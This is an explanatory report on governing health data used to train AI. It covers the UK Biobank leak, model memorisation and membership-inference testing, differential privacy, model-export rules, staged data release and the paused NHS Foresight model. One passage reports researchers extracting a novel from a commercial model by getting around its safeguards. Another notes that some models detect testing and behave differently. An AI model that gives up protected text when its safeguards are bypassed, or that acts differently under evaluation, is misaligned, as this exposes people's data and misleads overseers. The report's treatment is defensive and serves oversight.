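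UK Biobank's *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?* lists further requirements. Outside experts had to confirm that the platform was secure, and the public bodies that supply health records had to be satisfied too. Each project and institution also had to be up to date with its obligations, including deleting old data. In November, Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026) reported that UK Biobank would vet researchers and institutions more closely, monitor them more actively and punish breaches more firmly. The reopening was still in progress in December, when the University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026) invited researchers to hear what they could now take off the platform.

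UK Biobank promised to carry out all nine of its oversight committee's recommendations, as BioNews' *UK Biobank accepts data security recommendations* (2026) reported. These include a dedicated security team and tighter controls on downloads. The hardest recommendation to carry out may be removing data that researchers downloaded years ago.

### Downloaded data and data in a secure environment

Between 2012 and 2024, UK Biobank let researchers on more than 4,000 projects download volunteers' data to their own computers. The researchers promised to delete it when their projects ended. As of June 2026, UK Biobank had no confirmation of deletion from about 700 institutions. Some may have deleted the data without saying so, but UK Biobank can't tell which.

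| | Downloaded data | Data in a secure environment |
|---|---|---|
| Can the steward stop access? | Only by asking for deletion | Yes, UK Biobank did it in a day |
| Can it see what users do? | Mostly from their own reports | Yes, from login and transfer records |
| How might data leak? | From any copy, including one posted online by accident | Through borrowed accounts or disguised results |
| Who bears the cost? | Mostly the users | Mostly the steward, which must run the system and check outputs |

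Accidental leaks are common enough that UK Biobank searches for them. Journals often require researchers to publish their code, and some researchers upload the underlying data too. UK Biobank rates public code repositories by how much data they expose, and its staff ask for sensitive material to be removed, though others may have copied it by then.

The breach shows that data can still leak from a secure environment that has no output check, but it doesn't strengthen the case for downloads. UK Biobank could close its platform and search its logs, but it couldn't cut off access to the copies researchers had downloaded earlier or check how they were used. The UK Government had already decided to move NHS research from sharing copies of data to providing access inside secure environments.

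Output checks are expensive, though. UK Biobank estimates that checking everything by hand would take more than 80 full-time staff, so it is buying an automated system that uses AI to sort the files. HDR UK's *How to strengthen health data research following the UK Biobank incident* cites a survey in which the vast majority of British secure environments still relied on manual checks, and calls for methods that can handle more demanding work, such as training AI models.

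### Why a trained model is harder to check than a table

A table of results is fairly easy to check. If it shows that three people in a small town have a rare disease, the checker can see that they might be identified and ask the researcher to round the number or remove it. A trained model is harder to check because it may repeat a patient's record only when given certain prompts, and the checker doesn't know in advance which ones to try.

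The usual test for memorised text is to give the model the beginning of a passage from its training data and see whether it continues word for word. In 2025 A. Feder Cooper and colleagues tested books this way and found that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 42% of the first Harry Potter novel well enough to reproduce 50-token excerpts at least half the time. The models they tested had not memorised most of the other books.

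Those researchers had the weights, but an outsider can also extract text from a model that a company keeps on its own servers. In January 2026 Ahmed Ahmed and colleagues reported that they had extracted 76.8% of the same novel almost word for word from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 70.3% from xAI's Grok 3. They extracted 95.8% from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but only after getting around its safeguards. They extracted only 4% from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 before it refused to continue.

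A famous novel appears on the web many times, so these figures are a poor guide to how often a model would repeat one patient's letter. But they show that a model can refuse to repeat text that its weights contain. A steward should therefore have testers try to get around the safeguards, and give them the weights if possible.

A small dataset could easily fit inside a model. John Morris and colleagues estimated in 2025 that GPT-type models can memorise about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold about 25 billion bits, or 3 gigabytes. If each of the hospital's 200,000 letters has 3,000 characters, and each character carries about one bit of information once the text is compressed, the letters would take up 0.6 billion bits, around 2% of the model's capacity. Whether the model memorises them depends on the training, especially on how often each letter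 is repeated.

Medical models need a further test, because a correct guess is not always a leak. A model may predict that a patient with certain symptoms takes insulin because it has learned about diabetes in general. In 2025, Sana Tonekaboni and colleagues published a set of tests for health-record models meant to separate this from memorisation of a particular patient. They found that the models leaked more when the attacker already knew more about the patient. The practical risk is small if an attacker needs a dozen of someone's laboratory results to extract one more, but serious if age and a rare diagnosis are enough.

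### Finding out who was in the data

An attacker can also harm people without extracting any text. In a membership inference attack, the attacker tries to work out whether the training data included a particular record. If a hospital trained a model only on HIV patients, finding out that someone's record was in the training data would reveal that they have HIV.

A strong version of the attack uses comparison models. The attacker trains some models with the record and some without it, and measures how confidently each predicts the record. The attacker then checks which group the target model resembles more.

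Jamie Hayes and colleagues tested this attack in 2025 on language models with up to 1 billion parameters. It did better than chance, but under realistic conditions its score stayed below 0.7, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score is the probability that the attack ranks a random record from the training data above a random one from outside it. The verdict on an individual record was also often unstable and could change when the researchers repeated the training with a different random start.

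This is fairly reassuring for patients in a large, varied dataset, but less so for those in a small specialist dataset that a developer trains on repeatedly. An average can also hide a few very exposed people, so a steward should ask for results on the most unusual patients as well as the overall score.

### Differential privacy and what it costs

Passing these tests shows only that the attempted attacks failed. Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee against attacks in general, including ones not yet invented.

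The idea is to limit how much any one record can affect the finished model. Imagine training a model twice, once with a patient's record and once without it. For any set of possible resulting models, the method guarantees that

**probability with the record ≤ e^ε × probability without it + δ**

and the same with the two cases swapped. A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger privacy, and δ (delta) is a tiny allowance for exceptions. At ε = 2, e^ε is about 7.4, so an outcome with a 1% chance without the record can have at most about a 7.4% chance with it. At ε = 8, the factor is nearly 3,000 and the guarantee means very little, although real attacks may still fail.

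To get this guarantee, the training software limits how far each example can move the weights and then adds random noise. The noise hides individual records, but it also hides rare facts, which may be the reason a developer wanted the data.

Google's VaultGemma shows how much capability a model can lose when it is trained with differential privacy. Google trained this 1-billion-parameter language model with ε = 2 from the start and released it in September 2025. Google's researchers found no detectable memorisation, but they judged the model about as capable as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier. On TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, it scored about 11%, against about 40% for Google's ordinary model of the same size.

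The guarantee also depends on what counts as a record. VaultGemma protects sequences of 1,024 tokens, so a patient whose notes filled 20 sequences would get much weaker protection than someone with one short letter. A medical steward would need to define the record as everything about one patient.

No frontier developer is likely to accept a five-year setback across a whole model. A steward could instead ask the developer to pretrain the model normally and use differential privacy only when training on the steward's data. This reduces accuracy less, because the model has already learned language and general medicine from other material.

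### Rules for taking models out

Stewards that run secure environments have quite different rules on trained models, and the strictest do not allow them to be exported. Genomics England's *Current ruleset on the subject of trained Machine Learning models* allows researchers to train a model inside the environment and export its test results, but not the model. Genomics England also rejects projects intended to train a model for export. UK LLC, which links the data of long-running British population studies, bans all exports of AI models. Both stewards restrict exports because the weights may contain participants' information.

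These bans are easy to enforce, and they suit a study that only needs to answer a research question. But they rule out most medical products, because hospitals elsewhere could not use the model. The Foresight project, which also kept its weights inside an NHS environment, accepted this restriction.

HIC, which runs a secure environment at the University of Dundee, lets some models out after testing. HIC's *Guidance on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Models in our TRE* says staff use tools to "attack" a model and measure how much it discloses. HIC also checks models on the way in. Under its *Disclosure control of AI/ML models*, a researcher who brings in a trained model may have to show that it contains no data that HIC isn't allowed to hold. An imported model could otherwise bring in someone else's confidential records.

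British researchers have built free software called SACRO-ML for such checks. It runs membership inference and other attacks on a model and writes a report for the person who decides whether the model can be exported. The researchers designed it mainly for smaller models, such as those that predict whether a patient will return to hospital. A large language model accepts almost any text as input, so testers can try only a tiny fraction of the possible prompts.

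UK Biobank's *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) applications and models* allows researchers to share a model trained on volunteers' data unless it could retrieve the volunteers' records, generate equivalent ones or otherwise serve as a replacement for the data. Taken literally, this would rule out many generative models, but the researcher who wants to share the model is the one who judges the risk. In June 2026 UK Biobank's oversight committee saw a "reasonable prospect" that users could prompt such models into reproducing the training data, and asked for a faster review of the problem.

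### The American and British genomic rules

NIH's rule treats a generative model trained on controlled human genetic data like the data itself. In its *Request for Information on Responsibly Developing and Sharing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025), NIH gave the same reason for caution, warning that models may memorise and leak their training data. NIH gives no estimate there of how often this happens, and asks the public about both the size of the risk and remedies.

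Under the rule, NIH also forbids researchers to paste controlled data into a public AI tool, because that hands the data to the company that runs it. A team whose project is about to end can apply to renew it and so keep using its model while NIH works out a permanent policy. In December 2025, NIH (2025) asked for comments on a broader proposal to make its requirements for protecting research participants' data consistent.

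A breach of the sharing rule would be hard to notice. If a researcher secretly gave the weights to a company, NIH would probably have to learn of it from a colleague, a publication or the model's behaviour. The rule does at least settle whether the weights count as data.

Britain's Department of Health and Social Care responded to similar worries by publishing *Safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026) on 2 July. The guidance sets out how government-funded holders of human genetic data should decide on access, which security requirements apply and what to consider when an applicant is abroad. According to the Health Research Authority's *Our response to new guidance on safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026), the guidance relies on secure environments, controls on international access and the Five Safes.

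It is guidance, so a holder would not break the law just by ignoring it, but might put its funding at risk. Like the NIH rule, it does not cover data about viruses.

### Releasing data in stages

An output check comes at the end of training, when the developer has already spent its money and will press for approval. A steward can check the model earlier by handing over the data in batches and testing the model before releasing each new batch.

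Suppose the hospital divides its 200,000 letters into five batches of 40,000. It plants each batch with 600 invented letters that look real. After training on a batch, the developer gives outside testers a saved copy of the model, and they try to make it repeat the planted letters. If it repeats too many, the hospital withholds the next batch.

If testers find no leaks among *n* planted letters, they can be 95% confident only that the true leak rate is below about 3/*n*. With 600 planted letters, that limit is 0.5%, or up to about 200 of the 40,000 real letters in the first batch. If none of the 3,000 letters planted across all five batches leak, the limit falls to 0.1%, which is still up to about 200 real letters, but out of 200,000. The calculation assumes that the model is as likely to leak a real letter as a planted one, and that nobody finds a better attack later.

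The testers should repeat the old tests each time, because further training can make a model forget some records and memorise others. A researcher whom the Science Media Centre asked about the UK Biobank report made a similar argument about identifying people in health data, and wanted the review to be repeated because new AI models keep changing what is possible.

Under staged release, the threat to withhold the last batch may not deter the developer much, because models usually learn the most from the first batches and the developer keeps whatever the model has already learned. The hospital would do better to hold back something valuable until the end, such as permission to take the finished model out of the hospital's secure environment.

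### Lessons from clinical trials

Large clinical trials often have a data monitoring committee, which is a well-tested way to check on a long experiment while it is running. The committee is a small group of doctors and statisticians who are independent of the company or agency that pays for the trial. Before the trial begins, they agree on a charter that sets out who sits on the committee, what counts as a conflict of interest, when the members will look at the results and what would lead them to recommend stopping the trial.

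The committee sees which treatment is doing better, but the doctors who run the trial and usually the sponsor do not. If they knew, they might treat patients differently or stop enrolling them. After each review, the committee recommends that the trial continue, change or stop. The sponsor normally makes the final decision, so under most charters the committee has no veto.

This advice can lead organisers to stop a large trial. In 2002 the monitoring committee of the Women's Health Initiative, an American study, recommended ending a trial of combined hormone therapy in 16,608 women about three years early, because breast cancer cases had crossed a limit set in advance and the overall harms exceeded the benefits. The organisers stopped the treatment.

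The limits have to allow for repeated looks at the data. Researchers commonly call a difference significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero (a standard error measures how much the result would vary by chance). A treatment with no effect passes that threshold 5% of the time in a single test. If researchers test five times as the data accumulate, it passes at least once about 14% of the time.

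The O'Brien–Fleming method corrects for this by demanding much stronger evidence early on. For five equally spaced looks, the limit at look *k* is 2.04 × √(5/*k*):

| Look | Share of the data | Limit, in standard errors | Probability of a result this extreme by luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 4.56 | 1 in 200,000 |
| 2 | 40% | 3.23 | 1 in 800 |
| 3 | 60% | 2.63 | 1 in 120 |
| 4 | 80% | 2.28 | 1 in 44 |
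| 5 | 100% | 2.04 | 1 in 24 |

A steward could use most of this arrangement. Its charter would name the testers, the saved copies they will examine and the results that would stop the next batch. Setting the limits beforehand protects the steward if a developer that has already spent millions tries to explain away a bad result. The charter could also give the committee more power than a medical one has, because the hospital can agree not to release a batch without the committee's approval.

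The developer can't avoid seeing its own model and can test it at any time. The committee should instead keep its test questions secret, so that the developer can't train the model to pass them.

### Why AI tests have no clear endpoint

The numbers in the O'Brien–Fleming table would not transfer to AI. In a trial, the treatment stays the same while evidence about it accumulates, so it makes sense to distrust an early result. During a training run, the model itself changes. A worrying score at the first look may be accurate for that saved copy, and the score may be worse by the second look. A steward concerned about danger would probably want a low limit from the beginning. Trials also often require less evidence to stop for harm than for benefit.

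Trials also measure something people agree on, such as deaths or cases of cancer. A test of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon usually relies on questions or practice tasks, because nobody can run the real experiment, and experts disagree about which score would show serious danger. The score also depends on the testers, since better prompts, a search tool or a little further training may reveal an ability that the first attempt missed. Some models can also detect that they are being tested and behave differently.

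There is also no natural comparison group. A clinical trial randomly assigns hundreds of patients to each treatment, whereas a developer usually trains one large model once. Asking the model 1,000 questions gives a precise score on those questions, but measuring what the steward's data contributed would require a second training run without that data.

Leaks of patient records come closest to giving a clear point at which to stop training, because a tester can compare the model's answer with the original record. A charter could reasonably require training to stop as soon as the model reproduces one real patient's letter in full. If the model scores above the limit on a test for dangerous abilities, the release of data should pause while the committee orders more tests, because the score alone can't show whether the model is dangerous.

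## The Foresight model: a national health AI project paused over its data

In June 2025 NHS England paused work on Foresight, an AI model that researchers had trained on the records of about 57 million people. Some of those records came from family doctors (GPs), who had supplied them for Covid-19 research and did not know that anyone was using them to train AI. No test had shown that the model was dangerous or leaked records.

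### A model that predicts medical events

Researchers at University College London and King's College London first trained a smaller version of Foresight on data from 1.5 million patients of one London hospital. Ellershaw, Tomlinson and Dobson (2025), in *Foresight*, describe the national version's eight linked datasets, which contain about 8 billion medical events, or roughly 140 per person. The datasets covered GP and hospital care, deaths, and Covid tests and vaccinations, according to a conference abstract published by HDR UK (2025), the research institute that ran the wider programme.

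The researchers turned each patient's history into a sequence of tokens. Most tokens stood for coded events such as diagnoses and procedures, and others gave the patient's age, sex and ethnicity and the time between events. The model learned to predict the next token, as a chatbot's base model does. To make a forecast, the researchers can have the model continue one patient's history many times. If 30 out of 1,000 continuations include a heart attack within a year, the estimated risk is 3%.

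According to Ellershaw and colleagues, the team used the design of Meta's Llama models but started from random weights and trained Foresight only on NHS records, so it had none of the knowledge that Meta's models had learned from text. The *Observer* reported that the project used Llama 2, a model that Meta lets anyone download (Ball (2025), in *NHS England pauses AI project fed health data of 57m patients*), which is only partly right. Foresight had 243 million parameters, and training took four days on eight Nvidia chips.

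The team trained Foresight on events from 2018 to 2022 and tested it on events from 2023. They wanted to know how well it predicted hospital admission and death within 30 days of a Covid infection, and the risk of about 1,500 diseases over a year. They planned to compare it with a much simpler statistical model. They thought that if Foresight worked, the NHS might use it to find patients who needed preventive care, plan services or simulate clinical trials.

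All the work took place inside NHS England's secure data environment. Amazon and the software company Databricks supplied computing power, but they could not see the data or the model, or influence the research questions. The model and its predictions had to stay in the environment under the same agreement as the data.

The records were "de-identified", meaning that NHS England had replaced names, addresses, dates of birth and NHS numbers with a code. The campaign group medConfidential objected that this left every other field unchanged. Its July 2025 complaint, *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025), gives the example of a woman who has had three children. The dates of the births are almost certainly unique to her, so anyone who knew them could find her record and read the rest. HDR UK's abstract confirms that the timelines were accurate to the day.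 While the model stayed in its environment, this risk came mainly from the few people with access. The risk would have mattered more if the model had left that environment and could repeat parts of people's histories, and medConfidential says the project had not worked out how to show that the model couldn't repeat them.

### Who approved it

Foresight ran under a 2020 agreement for the COVID-IMPACT-UK programme. HDR UK had applied for the agreement through its British Heart Foundation Data Science Centre, and 16 universities shared legal responsibility for the data. The programme was to study how Covid affected people with other health conditions and how those conditions affected Covid. The GP records came from a special pandemic collection that researchers could use only for purposes related to Covid.

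The Data Science Centre's Approvals and Oversight Board, rather than NHS England, decided on individual projects. Under procedures quoted by medConfidential, the board could approve a project, approve it with conditions or reject it. A decision took about a month on average. The evidence suggests that this board approved Foresight. The British Heart Foundation's announcement of the model, *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs*, attributes the researchers' access to the environment to the centre's "rigorous approval processes".

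Other reviewers had seen the programme but, as far as their minutes show, not the model:

| Body | What it had considered before May 2025 |
|---|---|
| Approvals and Oversight Board | Individual projects, apparently including Foresight |
| Advisory Group for Data and its predecessor | The programme, many times from 2020 to 2024, with no mention of Foresight |
| Profession Advisory Group, which speaks for GPs | The programme, in June 2020 and July 2021, with no mention of Foresight |
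| Joint GP IT Committee | Nothing about the training, by its own account |

According to medConfidential, work on Foresight began in 2023, two years after the GPs' advisory group last reviewed the programme. NHS England was still citing those reviews in 2024, but nobody had asked the group whether its support for Covid studies extended to a generative model.

NHS England must have known about the project, because it ran the environment and promoted the model in a case study, but its own advisers heard about Foresight late. The universities announced the model on 7 May 2025 (King's College London, *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs*, 2025). On 15 May, a colleague from NHS England told its Advisory Group for Data about the model under "any other business". The group's minutes (NHS England Advisory Group for Data, 2025) describe a model already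 trained on data from about 57 million people. The group heard that this use of the data was "novel", that other researchers might want to do something similar, and that NHS England was working on the data used and on how to govern such projects. The minutes record a plan to discuss the subject again but no advice.

### The GPs' objection

On 29 May the Joint GP IT Committee emailed NHS England to ask it to pause the project and refer itself to the ICO. The committee belongs to the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP) and the British Medical Association (BMA), the doctors' union.

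The committee had not known that GP data collected for Covid research had gone into the model, according to Digital Health's *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* (2025). Patient Safety Learning's *Major AI project paused over patient data concerns* reported that the committee questioned whether the project was lawful, and GP leaders told Pulse, a magazine for GPs, that it was unclear whether NHS England had followed the correct processes. GPs are data controllers, so they are legally responsible for how others use their patients' records. The RCGP's chair, Kamila Hawthorne, cited this responsibility in a statement from RCGP (2025) and wanted to be sure that nobody was using the data beyond its agreed scope.

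NHS England had paused the project by 4 June. The next day it told the Advisory Group for Data that it had done so at the GP committee's request, and that its data protection office was reviewing how the data had been shared inside the environment. According to the minutes it published, NHS England also welcomed the GPs' comments and said it would work with them to make such projects more visible. It had also told the researchers that they could not start new projects under the Covid agreement.

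The GP committee had no power to order any of this, but it could embarrass NHS England, complain to the regulator and make GPs less willing to share data in future, which was evidently enough.

The RCGP and BMA could have objected before any training took place if the researchers had taken Foresight to the Profession Advisory Group in 2023. That group, which had seen the programme but not Foresight, also consists mainly of representatives from the two organisations.

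### The review of eight other projects

When NHS England closed the Covid agreement to new projects, eight were still in the queue. Foresight was not one of them. On 12 June, NHS England asked the Advisory Group for Data whether each of the eight should go ahead. The main question was whether each project was really about Covid, because all of them would use the pandemic GP records.

| Project | Members' view | Main reason |
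|---|---|---|
| Heart disease and cancer screening in people with severe mental illness | Supported | Covid might look secondary, but the project was within scope |
| Emergency visits for dental problems | Most opposed, two in favour | Covid not central enough, though a revised version might qualify |
| Care for people with an irregular heartbeat before and after the pandemic | Supported | Within scope and useful for national policy |
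| Stroke and dementia | Supported | Within scope, but the researchers should concentrate on Covid |
| Prescriptions for stroke survivors | Most opposed, two in favour if the researchers justified the link to Covid | Covid not central enough |
| Simulating the detection and treatment of aortic disease | Most opposed, two in favour | Covid was an addition to a wider project |
| Heart attack care for people with kidney disease or frailty | Supported | Within scope, without the planned future research |
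| Hospital and ambulance use in the last year of life | Four opposed, one unsure | Purpose too broad |

The group therefore supported four projects, and most members opposed the other four. medConfidential's complaint overstates the opposition by saying the majority were "not supported", when only half were not. The complaint also says HDR UK had already approved all eight. NHS England's minutes from the week before describe them as still under review by the research consortium, so the minutes can't show what the consortium's own board would have decided.

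Even so, four out of eight is a lot of projects to reach the last stage with a doubtful claim to the data. According to the minutes NHS England published, the document was also unclear about which datasets the researchers would use for every project. The group could not tell whether any of the projects involved AI, and asked NHS England to find out. It also wanted the universities to state in each application whether the project would create a model, and wanted to know what anyone would use the model for afterwards.

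The researchers later revised their applications. *The Adolescent Health Study*, a 2026 article by the campaigners at medConfidential about a planned study of teenagers, reports that most of the eight needed improvement before they met the standard. After seeing the new versions, the group still advised NHS England to check any future changes carefully against the Covid rules.

### Was Foresight Covid research?

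The researchers had a reasonable case. The pandemic affected people who never caught the virus, for example by delaying operations and cancer diagnoses. A model that predicts many diseases could help measure these indirect effects, and the team had planned to test it on them. They were also open about the restriction. Healthcare Management's *AI model to predict future health care needs*, a news report on the launch, noted that the model was restricted to Covid-related research and the researchers were exploring how to widen its scope.

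The critics could point to the researchers' own aims. Ellershaw and colleagues list three: to show that the NHS can use national data to train AI models at scale, to predict direct and indirect Covid outcomes, and to stimulate debate about how the NHS should use its data to improve care for all patients. Only the second is about Covid. medConfidential says that the press briefing barely mentioned the Covid limit and that NHS England edited its web pages to stress it only after the GPs complained. Judging by the launch coverage, this charge seems slightly overstated, but the wider ambitions for the model are clear.

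Nobody applied the test of 12 June to Foresight, so it is uncertain how the Advisory Group for Data would have decided. The aortic project ran into trouble because Covid was only one part of a wider project, and the same was arguably true of Foresight. But the group accepted the stroke and dementia project, which included general models for predicting risk, and only asked the researchers to focus on Covid.

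The purpose also affected whose records the researchers could use. Patients in England can opt out of having their confidential information used for research and planning. NHS England did not apply this opt-out to pandemic work, and medConfidential accepts this was legitimate in an emergency. But if Foresight was really a general AI project, the exception may not have covered it, and the researchers may have trained the model on the records of patients who had opted out.

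### Investigations without a published answer

NHS England has not published the outcome of its data protection review. In August 2025 the Advisory Group for Data heard another update on Foresight in a confidential session, and the minutes from NHS England give no details. When someone asked the ICO for its correspondence with NHS England about the model, the ICO withheld part of it, according to a September log entry from ICO (2025).

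The fullest account of the regulator's decision comes from medConfidential, a party to the dispute. It says that the BMA complained to the ICO, and that HDR UK replied that NHS England had made all the decisions about access. According to medConfidential, the ICO accepted this and found that NHS England, not HDR UK, was the data controller, so the complaint lapsed. medConfidential also says that the ICO accepted the description of Foresight as a Covid project, although the team had not followed NHS England's rules. If this account is right, the regulator did not consider a failure to follow NHS England's process enough to make the project unlawful.

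In August 2026 the researchers published a preprint about the project. In the passage medConfidential quotes, they say that before the pause they had trained several versions of the model, including one on the full training dataset. They had also generated predictions and calculated some overall scores, but they had not asked to export any of these results, so NHS England had not done an output check on them. HDR UK's abstract from October 2025 gives the pause as the reason no figures were available.

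medConfidential concludes that the publicity had no evidence behind it. In medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026), it gives the researchers three choices: they can produce checked results, admit that the press release was based on nothing, or admit that they ignored the Five Safes. This is unfair to the press release, which mostly described what such a model might do one day, and nobody needs results to describe a hope. The criticism fits NHS England's case study better, because it claimed that Foresight "demonstrates" significant potential benefits when no result had left the environment.

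The campaigners also think the preprint contradicts what HDR UK told the ICO. The preprint lists the Data Science Centre as the first contact for people who want the data, and it credits a senior HDR UK scientist with coordinating approvals. Neither detail proves much, since someone can take enquiries and coordinate approvals while NHS England makes the decisions. The board's written procedures are better evidence, because they gave the board the decision on each project.

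The project has not restarted. A July 2026 copy of NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* is marked "currently paused". After the preprint appeared, medConfidential said that nobody had submitted the project for fresh approval. It also alleges that HDR UK has asked to move its work to a secure environment in Wales. If so, another steward may face the same questions.

The government has loosened the rule that caused the dispute. According to MediFormatica, the health department was planning in November 2025 to open the pandemic GP data to research on other subjects, despite doctors' concerns. medConfidential says a formal direction followed in 2026. The plan's title, "GP Data for Consented Research", suggests it covers people who have agreed to join a study. Foresight's 57 million patients had not agreed to this, so the change would probably not have solved the project's problem.

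### What the pause required

NHS England could stop Foresight completely because it controlled the data, the computers and what could leave the environment. In July 2025 medConfidential understood that the model was in a locked folder inside the environment, and that NHS England had refused requests to take it out. When NHS England suspended access, the researchers could not keep training, use the finished model or publish their scores. NHS England could not have enforced the suspension on downloaded copies, as UK Biobank's experience shows.

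The pause still came too late to prevent the training. The GPs objected 22 days after the public announcement, and a complete training run took four days. A steward can't rely on objections arriving during such a short run, so it needs to publish its plans beforehand. Foresight had a page on the Data Science Centre's website, but medConfidential says NHS England's own register listed only the wider programme. An entry for each proposed model, published a month before training, would have given the GPs a chance to object in time.

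The original permission also needed clearer limits. It made sense to let a board of researchers approve Covid studies quickly in 2020, when delay could have led to deaths. But training a generative model differs from counting strokes, even when both use the same records. An agreement could require a new application whenever a project will create a model that can generate patient histories, or when its results will cover much more than the original subject. The steward would then have to decide on the model itself and would avoid a later argument about whether an old approval covered it.

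No one set a date for ending the pause, either. Eighteen months later, patients still don't know whether the project used their records properly, and doctors don't know whether the model works. If it does, the delay is also depriving patients of its benefits. NHS England could have given itself three months to approve the model, delete it, or order a new version trained without the GP records. Retraining would have taken only another four days on eight chips, though the new model would probably have been less accurate.

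### How a frontier developer differs

Only NHS England could give Foresight's researchers linked records for all of England, and without those records their model would have remained untrained. NHS England therefore had far more leverage over them than it would have over a general-purpose developer, which could carry on without the records.

A frontier developer also owns or rents its own computers, so NHS England could not close its data centre the way it could close Foresight's workspace. NHS England could still demand a new version trained without the GP data. Retraining Foresight would have taken less than a week, but for a frontier model it could mean repeating most of the training, and the company would have strong reason to fight the demand in court.

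The people involved had different incentives as well. Academics need NHS data for their next project, so they have a reason to cooperate with a pause. The Foresight team had also announced what it was doing, which a company using records without permission would be unlikely to do.

A steward could recreate some of NHS England's control by letting a developer train only inside a secure environment. That would suit a specialist medical model of Foresight's size. But a frontier developer would have to bring its unreleased weights and the rest of its training data into a system someone else controls, and would probably rather do without the records.

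## Keeping a steward independent

The board that apparently approved Foresight belonged to the research programme that wanted to build it. Nothing suggests that its members acted in bad faith. A steward is captured when its decisions shift towards the interests of those it oversees or depends on, and this rarely requires bad faith. Those people may pay the steward, choose its members, control what it knows, share its professional outlook, or be able to replace it. A frontier developer has far more money than a university department, so a steward for AI training would probably face more pressure than most health committees do.

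### A trust that earns more by approving

Under the revenue share that Chan and colleagues proposed, their public data trust would earn nothing from a request it refused.

Suppose the trustees expect a model to earn £5 billion, of which the trust would receive 2%, or £100 million. They also see a 5% chance that the model will cause £4 billion of damage, an expected loss of £200 million. If the trust's beneficiaries make up a tenth of the population and the damage falls evenly, they bear £20 million of that loss and receive the whole £100 million. Trustees who owe loyalty only to the beneficiaries then have a reason to approve the model, even though its expected cost to everyone else, £180 million, is more than it pays the trust. The example leaves out the model's other benefits. A strict legal duty to the beneficiaries makes this problem worse, so the trust's founding law would have to require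 trustees to count harm to outsiders as well.

Revenue sharing does help independence in one way, because a trust with its own income doesn't need to ask a minister for money every year. A legislature could keep this advantage by paying the revenue into a separate fund and giving the trust a fixed multi-year budget from it. Artists and others who receive money from the fund would still want approvals, but a refusal would no longer threaten the jobs of the people making it.

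Outsiders can spot this kind of capture in the accounts if the trust publishes what share of its income depends on approvals and what share comes from its largest payer. A trust that got half its budget from one developer would find it very hard to refuse that developer.

### Ethics boards that their clients pay

American medical research offers the best evidence on reviewers who charge applicants. An institutional review board must approve federally funded studies on people, as well as tests of new drugs and many devices. Most boards belong to universities or hospitals. Others are separate organisations that review studies for a fee, and the largest of these are companies. American officials call these boards "independent" because they are not part of the institution doing the research, but the boards depend on their clients for income.

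In 2009 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested the system undercover. *Human Subjects Research* (Kutz, 2009) describes how GAO investigators invented a company, a researcher with a forged medical licence, and a device to help women heal after surgery. The device resembled several of the regulator's examples of high-risk devices. The investigators sent their plan to three independent boards, which they chose because the initial paperwork looked less burdensome.

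One board unanimously approved the plan after minor edits and described the device in its minutes as "probably very safe". The investigators had falsely claimed that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had already cleared it. The board did not check this claim, although a search of the FDA's public database would have found no such clearance. The other two boards asked questions that the investigators couldn't answer. An employee of one called the plan "junk", and a member of the other called it the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board". ProPublica's *Reports Show Weaknesses in Oversight of Clinical Trials* identified the approving board as Coast IRB of Colorado, which later closed.

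The investigators also set up a fake board, with a website, a mailbox and advertisements promising "Fast Approval!" The health department registered it without checking the details. A real research company then asked the fake board, where nobody had medical expertise, to approve a new site for a trial involving invasive surgery.

The test can't show how often commercial boards fail, because GAO tried only three and picked them for their light paperwork. GAO also did not send the plan to a university board for comparison. Two of the three boards did their job, so paying a board a fee doesn't guarantee approval, but an applicant who can choose the board needs to find only one that is careless.

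Fourteen years later, GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023) found that independent boards' share of research on investigational drugs had risen from 25% in 2012 to 48% in 2021. Two groups with private equity owners, WCG and Advarra, accounted for about 92% of that share, or roughly 44% of all the research GAO counted. Two independent boards told GAO that approval took about three weeks, compared with about 18 weeks at two boards attached to institutions.

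Most of the experts GAO interviewed worried that the pursuit of profit or speed might have made investor-owned boards pay less attention to harm. But one said these boards had well-trained staff and better resources, and some said university boards were slow because their members were volunteers with other jobs. From 2010 to 2021, 7% of FDA inspections of independent boards found problems serious enough for official action, compared with 4% of all inspections. But the FDA doesn't choose boards at random, so the difference may come from which ones it inspected.

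University boards have conflicts of interest too. GAO cites a 2015 survey of academic board members in which a quarter of those who reported a conflict said they had voted on a study it affected.

Some independent boards bar sales staff from joining, forbid members to own shares in the company, and stop investors from seeing which studies are under review. These rules make sense, but experts told GAO there was no evidence that such practices lead to more ethical decisions. Neither federal regulator had measured how well the boards protect people.

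The main lesson for AI is the risk of letting developers choose their steward. A developer that can choose among similar archives already has better odds of approval. If stewards charged for each review, they would also have a reason to compete on leniency, and a steward advertising its speed in such a market would be a warning sign. A government could prevent much of this by deciding which steward reviews each request.

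### Reviewers from the applicant's own profession

Many committees that control genetic data consist mainly of the scientists who produced it. Shabani, Dyke and colleagues (2015), in *Controlled Access under Review*, argue that this creates a conflict of interest. A scientist who spent years collecting data may want to publish first, and can hold back a rival by refusing or delaying access. In a 2002 survey by Eric Campbell and colleagues, 47% of American geneticists who had asked other academics for data, materials or information about published research said that someone had refused at least one request in the past three years.

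The same conflict can also lead to undue approval. Scientists on a committee may favor requests from friends or from teams that offer them co-authorship. A committee may be too strict with competitors and too generous to collaborators, so counting its approvals can't show whether it is captured. Shabani and colleagues argue that this can happen but don't count bad decisions, so how often it happens is unknown.

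A steward for hazardous biological data would need virologists and machine-learning researchers. The virologists may want their field to keep growing, while the machine-learning researchers may have worked for the applicant, own shares in it or hope for a job there. Even without such ties, people with the same training tend to consider the same risks normal. A membership list that includes past employers and financial interests can reveal some of these influences. A breakdown of refusals by type of applicant would reveal more, especially if the steward refused outsiders much more often than colleagues with similar plans.

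### How NHS England's staff joined its advisory group

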